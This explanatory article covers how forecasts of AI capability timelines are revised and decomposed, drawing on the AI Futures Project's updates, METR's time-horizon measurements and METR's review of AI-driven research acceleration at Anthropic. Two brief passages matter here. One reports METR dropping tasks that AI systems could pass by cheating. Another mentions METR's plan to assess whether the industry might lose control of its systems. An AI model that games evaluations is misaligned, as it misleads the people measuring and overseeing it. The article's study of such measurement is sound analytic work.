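# Documenting and explaining revisions to AI capability and risk forecasts

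## What a forecast revision is

A forecast revision is a change from one published forecast to a later one, by the same forecaster and for the same quantity. Finance ministries revise growth forecasts, and epidemiologists revise case projections. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities, such as doing all the work of a software engineer, and how much harm those systems may cause. They also revise their forecasts, sometimes within a few months.

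Readers can learn little from a revised date without knowing why it changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his middle estimate for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland could have found a mistake in his method, learned something new about AI companies, or started to forecast a slightly different event. Readers should draw a different lesson in each case, but the two dates would look the same.

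### Who makes the forecasts

Modelling groups build mathematical models and publish the results. Lifland belongs to one, the AI Futures Project, which became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence about a year after they automate coding. Other modellers rely more directly on data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

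Expert panels put the same questions to many specialists and publish the spread of answers. The answers usually don't come from a shared model, so revisions are hard to explain, and a panel's middle answer can change simply because different people replied. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from the public and keep a dated record of them, which can help trace a forecaster's past views. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed the views of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, the earliest number it could find was a 2018 Metaculus entry giving a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says this entry "maybe" implies a middle estimate of 2070.

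Evaluators test AI systems and examine what developers claim about them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. AI companies give it access to, and free use of, their models but don't pay it for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Evaluators also make forecasts. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan for regular assessments, based partly on extrapolation, of whether the industry might lose control of its systems. Evaluators check other people's forecasts too. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and judged that Anthropic's staff survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

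AI developers also make forecasts, but unlike most forecasters, they hold evidence that the public cannot see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data, and that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the public version. Developers can also change the outcome they are forecasting by slowing down.

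### The parts of a forecast

Every forecast has a target, the precisely defined event or quantity it predicts. The phrase "AI timelines" is too ambiguous to be a target. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by it, from the arrival of a system with some particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. When the interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* asked Lifland why he expected superhuman AI so soon, Lifland first asked which milestone he had in mind, since the answer depended on it. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to sharpen the definition before anyone could hope to prove the prediction true or false.

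The AI Futures Project uses several forecast targets. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher extends this idea to all AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

To forecast such events, modellers extrapolate from things they can measure now. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading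 It* explains that METR scores tasks by human time because AI systems soon master any ordinary test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, where 1 means no speedup and 2 means the same work takes half the time. Estimates vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought was too low, and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4.

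A model turns such measurements into a date. The quantities that a forecaster feeds into it are its inputs. Lifland and colleagues describe a model simple enough to work by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level that corresponds to Automated Coder:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's inputs in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. The fraction is then 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. If the other inputs stay the same, a current uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's range, moves the date to May 2029. A doubling time of 3.6 months, one reading of Anthropic's surveys, moves it to November 2027.

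Forecasters usually adjust a model's output for what the model leaves out before publishing it as their own view, and the result is an all-things-considered forecast. In January 2026, Lifland's date for Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's output, and his date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier, because he thought progress between the two milestones was too slow in the model.

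The last part of a forecast is its conditions, which must hold for the forecast to apply. A conditional forecast states them, but many forecasts don't. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates were for the world as it will unfold, including any laws or pauses, or for a world in which AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its supporting documents implied the first, while some of its authors were assuming the second. The group then chose the second. Two people who agree on every technical question can publish dates years apart if only one of them has allowed for government intervention.

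### Median and mode

A careful forecast of a date is a probability distribution, a set of probabilities spread over the possible dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. Here is an invented distribution for some milestone:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
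| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 9% | 49% |
| 2031 | 7% | 56% |
| 2032–2035 (4% a year) | 16% | 72% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 87% |
| After 2045, or never | 13% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, the most likely single year at 18%. The median is 2031, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Someone who takes "2028" as the forecast misses that the forecaster sees a 72% chance that the milestone will not be reached by the end of that year.

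The gap comes from the long right-hand tail. A milestone cannot arrive before today, but it can be delayed for decades. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for Automated Coder, for example, gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. *AI 2027* took its name from a year near its authors' modes, but their medians at publication were mostly later, which several newspapers missed.

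The choice of statistic can also hide a revision. If the forecaster in the table shifts ten points from 2030 and 2031 to the last row, the median moves to the end of 2032, but the mode stays at 2028.

Modellers sometimes publish another date, the one their model gives when every parameter is set to its median value. This date can differ from the median of the full distribution. Suppose a milestone requires two steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so setting both to their medians gives a total of two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year. There is a 48% chance that exactly one takes five years, for a total of six, so six years is both the median and the mode. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* raised the same problem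 with scenarios, saying that a writer who keeps asking what is most likely to happen next will tend to end up with too early a date.

### Revisions and errors

A revision is the change from one forecast to a later one. A forecaster can calculate it on the day the new forecast comes out, but can't calculate the forecast error, which is the difference between a forecast and what happened, until the outcome is known. Until then, nobody knows whether the revision made the forecast better or worse.

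A forecast revision is a change in what a forecaster expects, often prompted by an error in an earlier forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes both an error and a revision. Its author had expected time horizons to be about 4 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks, but the gap now looks more like 20 times. He acknowledges this error and has also revised his forecast towards faster progress this year.

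Part of an error may come from the inputs and part from the model. Model error is the part that would remain if every input had been known correctly. Write f for the model, x̂ for the inputs the forecaster assumed, x for the inputs that occurred and y for the outcome:

f(x̂) − y = [f(x̂) − f(x)] + [f(x) − y]

The first bracket is the error due to inputs and the second is the model error. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a capability index for every doubling of computing power. The forecaster assumes five doublings and predicts a rise of 10 points, but only three doublings happen and the index rises by 7. The forecast was 3 points too high. With the right input, the model would have given 6, which is 1 point too low. The wrong input therefore added 4 points to the forecast, and the model error offset 1 of them.

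Subtraction of this kind works for single numbers, but it is harder to say that a probability distribution was wrong at all. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the fastest of their distributions had given a figure that high less than a 4% chance. But events with a 4% chance happen about one time in 25, even when the forecaster is well calibrated. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR put Anthropic's overall pace at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The result is therefore evidence against the forecasting model, but does not refute it.

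### Six sources of change

A published forecast can change for six reasons, and more than one may be at work in the same revision.

- New observations: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, added data from newly tested systems such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had kept up the recent fast trend.
- A changed measuring instrument: METR (2026) moved its time-horizon estimates to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and the figures for many existing models changed although the models had not.
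- A corrected model: the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model for *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and full automation of coding came out about three to five years later, largely because the new version had AI speeding up research less in the years before that point.
- Changed inputs: Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, remarked in August 2026 that its model still ran on data from December and that he now expected companies to spend more on AI.
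- An intervention, meaning a deliberate action that changes the outcome: if AI companies or governments agreed to hold back the frontier, Mowshowitz points out, timelines would lengthen.
- A changed target or condition: the AI Futures Project used to forecast a "superhuman coder" and now forecasts the slightly less demanding Automated Coder.

A forecast for a new target is not strictly a revision, because it predicts a different quantity. It is on the list because it looks like a revision to anyone comparing headlines. Interventions are deliberate actions, but they can be confused with changed inputs. For example, a law that caps computing power also lowers the amount of computing power that a modeller enters. If a forecast is conditional on no slowdown and a slowdown happens, the forecast no longer applies, but that does not make it wrong.

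Revisions caused by new data and revisions caused by a corrected model affect trust in a forecaster's other forecasts differently. If a forecaster moves a date because chip factories produced less than expected, her rule linking chips to capability may be no less reliable than before, and her other forecasts need only the new chip figure. If she corrects a fault in the model, the same fault may have affected everything the model produced. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project removed a shortcut from its code that treated today's rate of progress as though humans alone were producing it. Because AI now does part of the work, the shortcut would have made the forecast dates too early for Automated Coder and any later milestone whose date depends on it.

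The model published with *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. He still adds time to the new model's output for the same reason, but less, because he and his colleagues have tested that model more thoroughly.

A changed input sometimes reflects a forecasting mistake. A forecaster who gave a narrow range for spending, and then saw spending land far outside it, was overconfident about that input and may well be overconfident in her other ranges. It is also not always clear which kind of change a surprise calls for. After METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model. They considered different parameter values and model structures but could not reach a strong conclusion. They published new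 dates anyway, given the urgency, which leaves their readers unsure how far to discount the model's other results.

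## Splitting a revision into its causes

Forecasters often change several things between one forecast and the next, and the two published dates show only the combined effect. A forecaster who has kept her old model and its inputs can measure the separate effects. She first reruns the old model to check that it reproduces the published date. Then she replaces one element, such as a parameter, a dataset or a piece of code, with its new version, reruns the model and records how far the date moved. She keeps each replacement as she makes the next, until she has made them all. The last run gives the new forecast, and the recorded shifts add up to the whole revision.

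If the initial rerun gives a different date from the published one, something has changed that is not on her list, perhaps a software library or a hand adjustment that nobody wrote down. Without this check, she would attribute the effect of the unlisted change to one she knows about.

### A worked example

The AI Futures Project's simple uplift model estimates the time until Automated Coder by counting how many more times uplift minus one must double to reach its level at that milestone, then multiplying that count by the doubling time. With Kokotajlo's inputs of August 2026 (an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder), the result is 5 × log₂ 19, or 21.2 months. If a forecaster lowered today's uplift to 1.7 and shortened the doubling time to 3.5 months, the result would be 3.5 × log₂ (19 ÷ 0.7), or 16.7 months, which is about 4.6 months sooner.

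Both new values come from evidence that Lifland and colleagues discussed in August, though nobody in the group made this revision. The 1.7 is a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, of how much AI speeds up AI research labour as a whole. The 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every two months. But the later survey asked about Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, so the group lengthened the doubling time to allow for this.

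The two changes pull in opposite directions. A lower starting point delays the milestone, and faster doubling brings it closer. How many months each one accounts for depends on which the forecaster replaces first:

| Order of replacement | Lower starting uplift | Faster doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting uplift first | +2.6 months | −7.1 months | −4.6 months |
| Doubling time first | +1.8 months | −6.4 months | −4.6 months |
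| Average of the two orders | +2.2 months | −6.8 months | −4.6 months |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the top row.)

Lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.7 means that AI has about half a doubling further to go, which takes 2.6 months at the old rate and 1.8 at the new one. The gap of 0.8 months exists only because both inputs changed, but the sequential method assigns it all to whichever input comes last. The gap is small here, but it can be large in a model where many inputs multiply each other. A forecaster who wants to play down one cause can do so by choosing the order.

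### Averaging over every order

The usual remedy is to run the replacements in every possible order and average each element's shift. The result is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. For an element i out of n elements, it is

effect of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

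S is a set of elements that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the forecast when the elements in S have their new values and all the others have their old ones. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the elements in S come before i, and the second is the change in the forecast when i gets its new value after them.

With two elements, this is the average in the bottom row of the table. Suppose the forecaster also raises the uplift at Automated Coder from 20 to 32, the median figure in the group's full model. The new forecast is 19.1 months. The three elements can be changed in six orders, which together require eight different runs. The total revision of −2.1 months splits into +2.2 for the lower starting uplift, +3.0 for the higher finishing uplift and −7.3 for faster doubling. Depending on the order, the effect of faster doubling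 ranges from −6.4 to −8.2 months.

The number of runs doubles with each extra element, so ten elements need 1,024 runs. This is feasible if the simulation is fast. If it is slow, a forecaster can get a good approximation by sampling some of the orders at random.

The averages still depend on how the forecaster draws up the list of elements. Suppose a forecast is the product of three quantities, and each rises from 1 to 2, so the forecast rises from 1 to 8. The Shapley value gives each quantity a third of the increase, about 2.33. If the forecaster treats two of them as a single element, the third gets 2.5, although it still rises from 1 to 2. Forecasters should therefore settle the list before they see the results and keep it the same from one revision to the next.

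When a forecast is a probability distribution, the forecaster has to rerun the whole simulation at each step and choose a statistic to follow, such as the median date or the chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The split can differ considerably depending on the statistic. For instance, a change that mostly lengthens the right-hand tail may barely move the 10th percentile. The forecaster should also reuse the same random draws in every run, so that simulation noise isn't mistaken for the effect of a change.

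### Time passing between forecasts

The worked example treats both forecasts as if they were made on the same day. Usually months pass between them, and the old forecast already included a prediction for those months. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, Kokotajlo's inputs imply an uplift of about 2.5 three months later. If a survey then measures 2.5, the remaining time is three months shorter and the arrival date doesn't change, so there is no revision to explain. If the survey measures 2 again, the arrival date moves three months later even though the input hasn't changed.

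A forecaster should first work out what the old forecast implied for the new date, then compare the new data with that. It also helps to split the revision to the calendar date of arrival rather than to "months remaining", which falls as time passes even if the predicted date stays the same.

### Why a number changed

Replacing elements one at a time shows which number moved the date, but not why the forecaster changed that number. In the worked example, the forecaster could have cut today's uplift from 2 to 1.7 because of a new survey or because they found a mistake. The definition could also have changed, since Greenblatt's figure covers all AI research labour and Kokotajlo's covers only coding.

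Measurements of uplift are hard to interpret even when the definition stays fixed. METR began a new experiment on developers' productivity in August 2025 and concluded that its results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably excluded the people whom AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and it doubted some of its records of time spent. A forecaster who lowered her uplift input because of this experiment, then raised it after METR recruited differently, would move her date twice without any change in AI. She needs to record the reason for each change next to its size.

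### How budget offices publish their splits

Public finance has a longer tradition of splitting revisions into their causes. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, publishes a baseline that assumes current laws stay in place. When it updates the baseline, it sorts the changes into three categories. Legislative changes come from laws passed since the previous baseline, economic changes come from a new outlook for variables such as inflation, interest rates and growth, and technical changes are everything else.

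In June 2024, CBO raised its projection of total deficits for 2025 to 2034 by $2.1 trillion and attributed $1.6 trillion of the increase to legislation. Congress had passed $95 billion in emergency funding for Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific, and CBO's baseline rules require it to assume that such funding will continue every year and grow with inflation. That assumption added $0.9 trillion. The attribution is accurate under CBO's conventions, but a reader who doesn't know them will think Congress voted to spend far more than it did.

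The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official forecasts, separates the effects of new policy from other causes of revision. It first updates the forecast without any new policy and calls the result the pre-measures forecast. It then adds the effects of the government's decisions. The table shows this split for two 2025 forecasts of the current budget balance (revenue minus day-to-day spending) in 2029–30, in billions of pounds.

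| | March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous forecast | +9.9 | +9.9 |
| Changes before new policy | −14.0 | −5.7 |
| Forecast before new policy | −4.1 | +4.2 |
| Effect of new policy | +14.0 | +17.5 |
| New forecast | +9.9 | +21.7 |

The March column shows why a forecaster should publish a split even when the headline forecast has not changed. The forecast stayed at £9.9 billion, but the outlook had worsened by £14 billion and the government had made up the difference by cutting welfare and departmental spending, stepping up the collection of unpaid tax and changing planning rules. The two rows are not independent causes, because the Chancellor chose her policies after seeing the pre-measures forecast, to keep this balance out of deficit as her own fiscal rule required.

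The OBR always adds policy last, which makes its forecasts comparable with each other but attributes to policy any effect that arises only in combination with other changes. Choosing which heading an effect belongs under also takes judgement. In March 2025 the OBR counted £3.4 billion of the improvement as an effect of planning reform, because it expected more housebuilding to grow the economy and raise revenue. A different agency might have classified that as an economic change.

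Neither agency's main headings separate the effects of correcting a model from the effects of new data. If tax receipts come in lower than expected and CBO also corrects the equation that predicts them, CBO counts both effects as technical. The distinction between model corrections and new data matters a great deal for AI forecasts.

### The corrections of mid-2025

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions more fully than most AI forecasters do. Its record since *AI 2027* shows how much readers can learn from a list of reasons without knowing how much each one changed the forecast.

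In mid-2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Much of it concerned superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Lifland had given this a 45% probability even before allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. titotal objected that the data did not support superexponential growth and that the particular curve was arbitrary, since many curves fit the few data points and lead to very different dates. titotal also criticised Lifland for using his own judgement to estimate when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, rather than the curve fitted for that purpose.

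Lifland defended most of the model. He argued that no forecast of this kind can include every important factor and still rest only on measured trends, and that an imperfect published model at least lets critics see where the dates come from. But he withdrew one of his arguments for superexponential growth. He also agreed that the RE-Bench dates did not fit well with the time-horizon trend, and that a graph the group had posted poorly represented how the model usually behaves. The group paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change his overall median, but later added a note that it plausibly would.

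Lifland's forecast did move, though the part titotal's critique played is unclear. According to the AI Futures Project's own history, his median for AI that matches top human experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July. He attributes the change to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". The corrections count as model error, but some may predate the critique, because Lifland had already put an updated version of the model online without announcing it. That version's medians for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 for the two versions released with *AI 2027*.

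"Downlift" almost certainly refers to a METR trial from the same month, whose summary appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Taking 19% longer corresponds to an uplift of about 0.84, and the simple uplift formula has no solution for any value below 1.

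Lifland's two-year shift had at least two different kinds of cause, corrections to the model and new evidence from METR's trial. He did not say how much each contributed, though he could have found out by running the corrected model with the old assumptions about uplift. Readers had good reason to doubt the group's other model outputs if the corrections caused nearly all of the shift, but much less reason if the trial did.

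Kokotajlo's median changed over the same months in a different way. In August 2025 he moved it from 2028 to the end of 2029, and said that he broadly agreed with Greenblatt's view after talking with him. In November he moved it to "around 2030" because events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Rerunning a model could not have separated either change into its causes.

### The December 2025 model

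In December 2025 the group replaced its model, and its forecast for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The group attributed this change largely to correcting the model.

The forecasters' personal views changed on a different timetable. Lifland moved his median from 2033 to 2035 in November, after seeing intermediate results, and it was still 2035 in January. Comparing his views just before and just after publication would have shown no revision, even though the published model output had moved by years.

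Readers who compared the wrong pair of numbers saw too large a change, as several newspapers did in January. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the model, one commenter wrote that they trusted the group somewhat less after a delay from 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo replied that the medians had been later than 2027 from the start, with his own at 2028 and Lifland's in the early 2030s. Another commenter, a physician, praised the group for changing its conclusions because the model's structure had improved, without waiting for new data. Both commenters were reacting to a model correction, and either reaction is reasonable, since the new model may be better but the correction is also evidence that the old one was wrong by several years.

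A forecaster can't always replace a model piece by piece, because parts of the new model may have no counterparts in the old one. She can still treat the model as a single element, running the old model on the new data and, if the inputs allow it, the new model on the old data. This is enough to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model.

Later revisions are easier to split into their causes if the modeller turns points of disagreement into adjustable parameters. One commenter thought that superexponential growth was implausible and that a far shorter time horizon would be enough for superhuman coding. Kokotajlo pointed out that users can represent this view in the new model by setting one parameter to 1, which makes growth purely exponential, and lowering the time horizon required for Automated Coder. If the group changes its mind on this question, it will be able to measure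 how many months the change moves the forecast.

### April 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They listed four main reasons:

| Stated reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Changed measuring instrument |
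| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New observations |
| Doubling time of the time horizon cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Changed parameter, for mixed reasons |
| Horizon required for Automated Coder, at 80% success, cut from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo only) | Changed link between the measurement and the target |

The four reasons overlap. The group said it shortened the doubling time partly because METR's new version showed a faster trend and partly because the new models had continued that trend. The top two reasons therefore have much of their effect through the doubling time, and giving each row its own number of months would count some months twice. For the shorter doubling time, the group also cited further analysis of data it already had, which is closer to correcting an earlier estimate than to learning something new about AI.

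The cut in the required horizon is also hard to classify, because a new observation prompted a change to part of the forecasting model. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the score he thinks an AI system needs on METR's test to qualify as an Automated Coder. The definition of Automated Coder did not change.

The group gave old and new values for these two parameters and a total shift for each forecaster, but did not say how much each reason contributed. A rough calculation suggests how Kokotajlo's shift might divide. It assumes 2,000 working hours in a year and steady exponential growth from the 27 minutes that Claude Opus 4.5 managed at 80% success. Reaching a three-year horizon then takes about 13.7 doublings, and a one-year horizon about 12.1. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 19 months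 and the lower horizon requirement by about 7.5 months.

The total of 27 months is well above the year and a half by which Kokotajlo moved his forecast, because growth in his model speeds up over time. The proportions are more informative than the months. Nearly three quarters of the shift comes from the doubling time, and the true share may well be larger, because the last few doublings pass quickly when growth accelerates, so skipping them saves little time.

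Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although he cut the doubling time by less and did not change the required horizon. His required horizon in the December model was about 125 years. Reaching a horizon that long takes many more doublings, so each month cut from the doubling time brings his forecast forward by more. The same new evidence can produce revisions of different sizes, depending on what each forecaster already believed.

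The list may also be incomplete. The group introduced it with the word "include" and then mentioned other evidence, such as the annualised revenue of the coding tool Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. It also gave some weight to AI company researchers repeating their predictions of early automation. It did not say whether any of this evidence moved the medians beyond the effect of the parameters.

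The AI Futures Project has occasionally published the size of a single change. In August 2026, Kokotajlo set his median one month earlier than the model's output to account for how closely events were tracking *AI 2027*. That month the group also added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run, and it charted the forecasts before and after this addition under both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters. The chart applies the one-at-a-time method to one of several changes. The group did not estimate how its new no-slowdown condition affected the August dates.

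### November 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic

The revision of November 2026 was larger and came less than three months later. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August even Kokotajlo, who has the earliest dates in the group, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the biggest of many influences on them was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

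METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 this index has risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account, gives the rates as roughly 15 points a year before and 29 after.

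The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. When METR varied its assumptions, such as how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error. METR's overall judgement that progress is about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks.

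METR then split the acceleration by cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and concluded that AI accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026. METR guessed that AI's share was perhaps 80%. Researchers had told METR that they now try ideas they would once have skipped, because AI agents write the code and monitor the experiments. METR also thought other factors had probably helped when the acceleration began in late 2025, so AI's share has changed over time.

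Lifland and colleagues calculated an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 from these figures. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and adding 80% of that increase (0.72) to the original rate of 1 gives about 1.7. The result depends heavily on both inputs. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80% share, it is about 1.3. With METR's 1.9 and a 50% share, it is about 1.45.

A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity, because research depends on more than labour. In informal polls reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

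The group used several methods to get from this speedup to a date for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
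| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The table gives alternative forecasts, so the differences between rows don't measure the effects of separate causes. Only the top row comes close to a proper split. The group kept the August model and its parameter distributions, discarded every simulated future inconsistent with METR's estimate, and took the median of the rest. This isolates the effect of the new observation under the old model. But the August model had assigned a low probability to so large a speedup, so very few futures remained, and the February date depends on that small and unusual set. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

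Judging by the stated reasons, the November revision mainly responds to a new observation. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who made a major update on METR's report was right to do so but must have made a mistake earlier, because much of the evidence was already public. Six weeks before, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. AI companies had also been saying openly that they were close to automating their research.

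He has a point, and a model that gave the outcome less than a 4% chance needs explaining. But METR's report added to the earlier figures, which came from Anthropic's account of its own progress. METR is independent of the company and had seen its internal data, so forecasters could reasonably have given Anthropic's claims little weight in September and more in November. If they did, the revision is partly a change in how much they trusted Anthropic, and the group did not estimate the size of that change.

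Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, METR reports, removed most of the key evidence. The rising trend in scores is public, including scores for unreleased models. According to 凤凰网, the estimates of algorithmic progress and the evidence for ruling out training compute are not public. Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 but have much less evidence for judging the 80%, and the 1.7 depends on both. METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

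METR and Anthropic interpreted that evidence slightly differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

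Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that an exact account of what drives the speedup could show competitors how to go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. In the meantime, other forecasters can rerun METR's calculation with any share they like for AI, but they cannot tell from public evidence which share is right.

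## When the measurement of AI progress changes

A forecast can move by months even when no AI system has become better or worse, because forecasters extrapolate from measurements and evaluators revise those measurements. A new version of METR's time horizons was one reason Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates in April 2026.

Suppose a forecaster estimates when AI systems will complete half of all month-long tasks by extending the trend since 2023 from Claude Opus 4.5. Like METR, she counts a month as 167 working hours. In METR's original series, Time Horizon 1.0, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time is 165 days, so the milestone comes about 28 months after Opus 4.5. In Time Horizon 1.1, the figures are 320 minutes and 131 days, so it comes after about 21 months. The date moves more than six months earlier, and the shorter doubling time accounts for nearly all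 of the change.

### What METR changed in January 2026

To estimate a horizon, METR has an AI system attempt each task several times and estimates how long the task takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The result depends on the tasks, the software that runs them and the curve. METR changed the tasks and the software in January 2026 and corrected the curve in March.

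METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, leaving 102 of the original tasks unchanged. Most of the tasks it removed or changed were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

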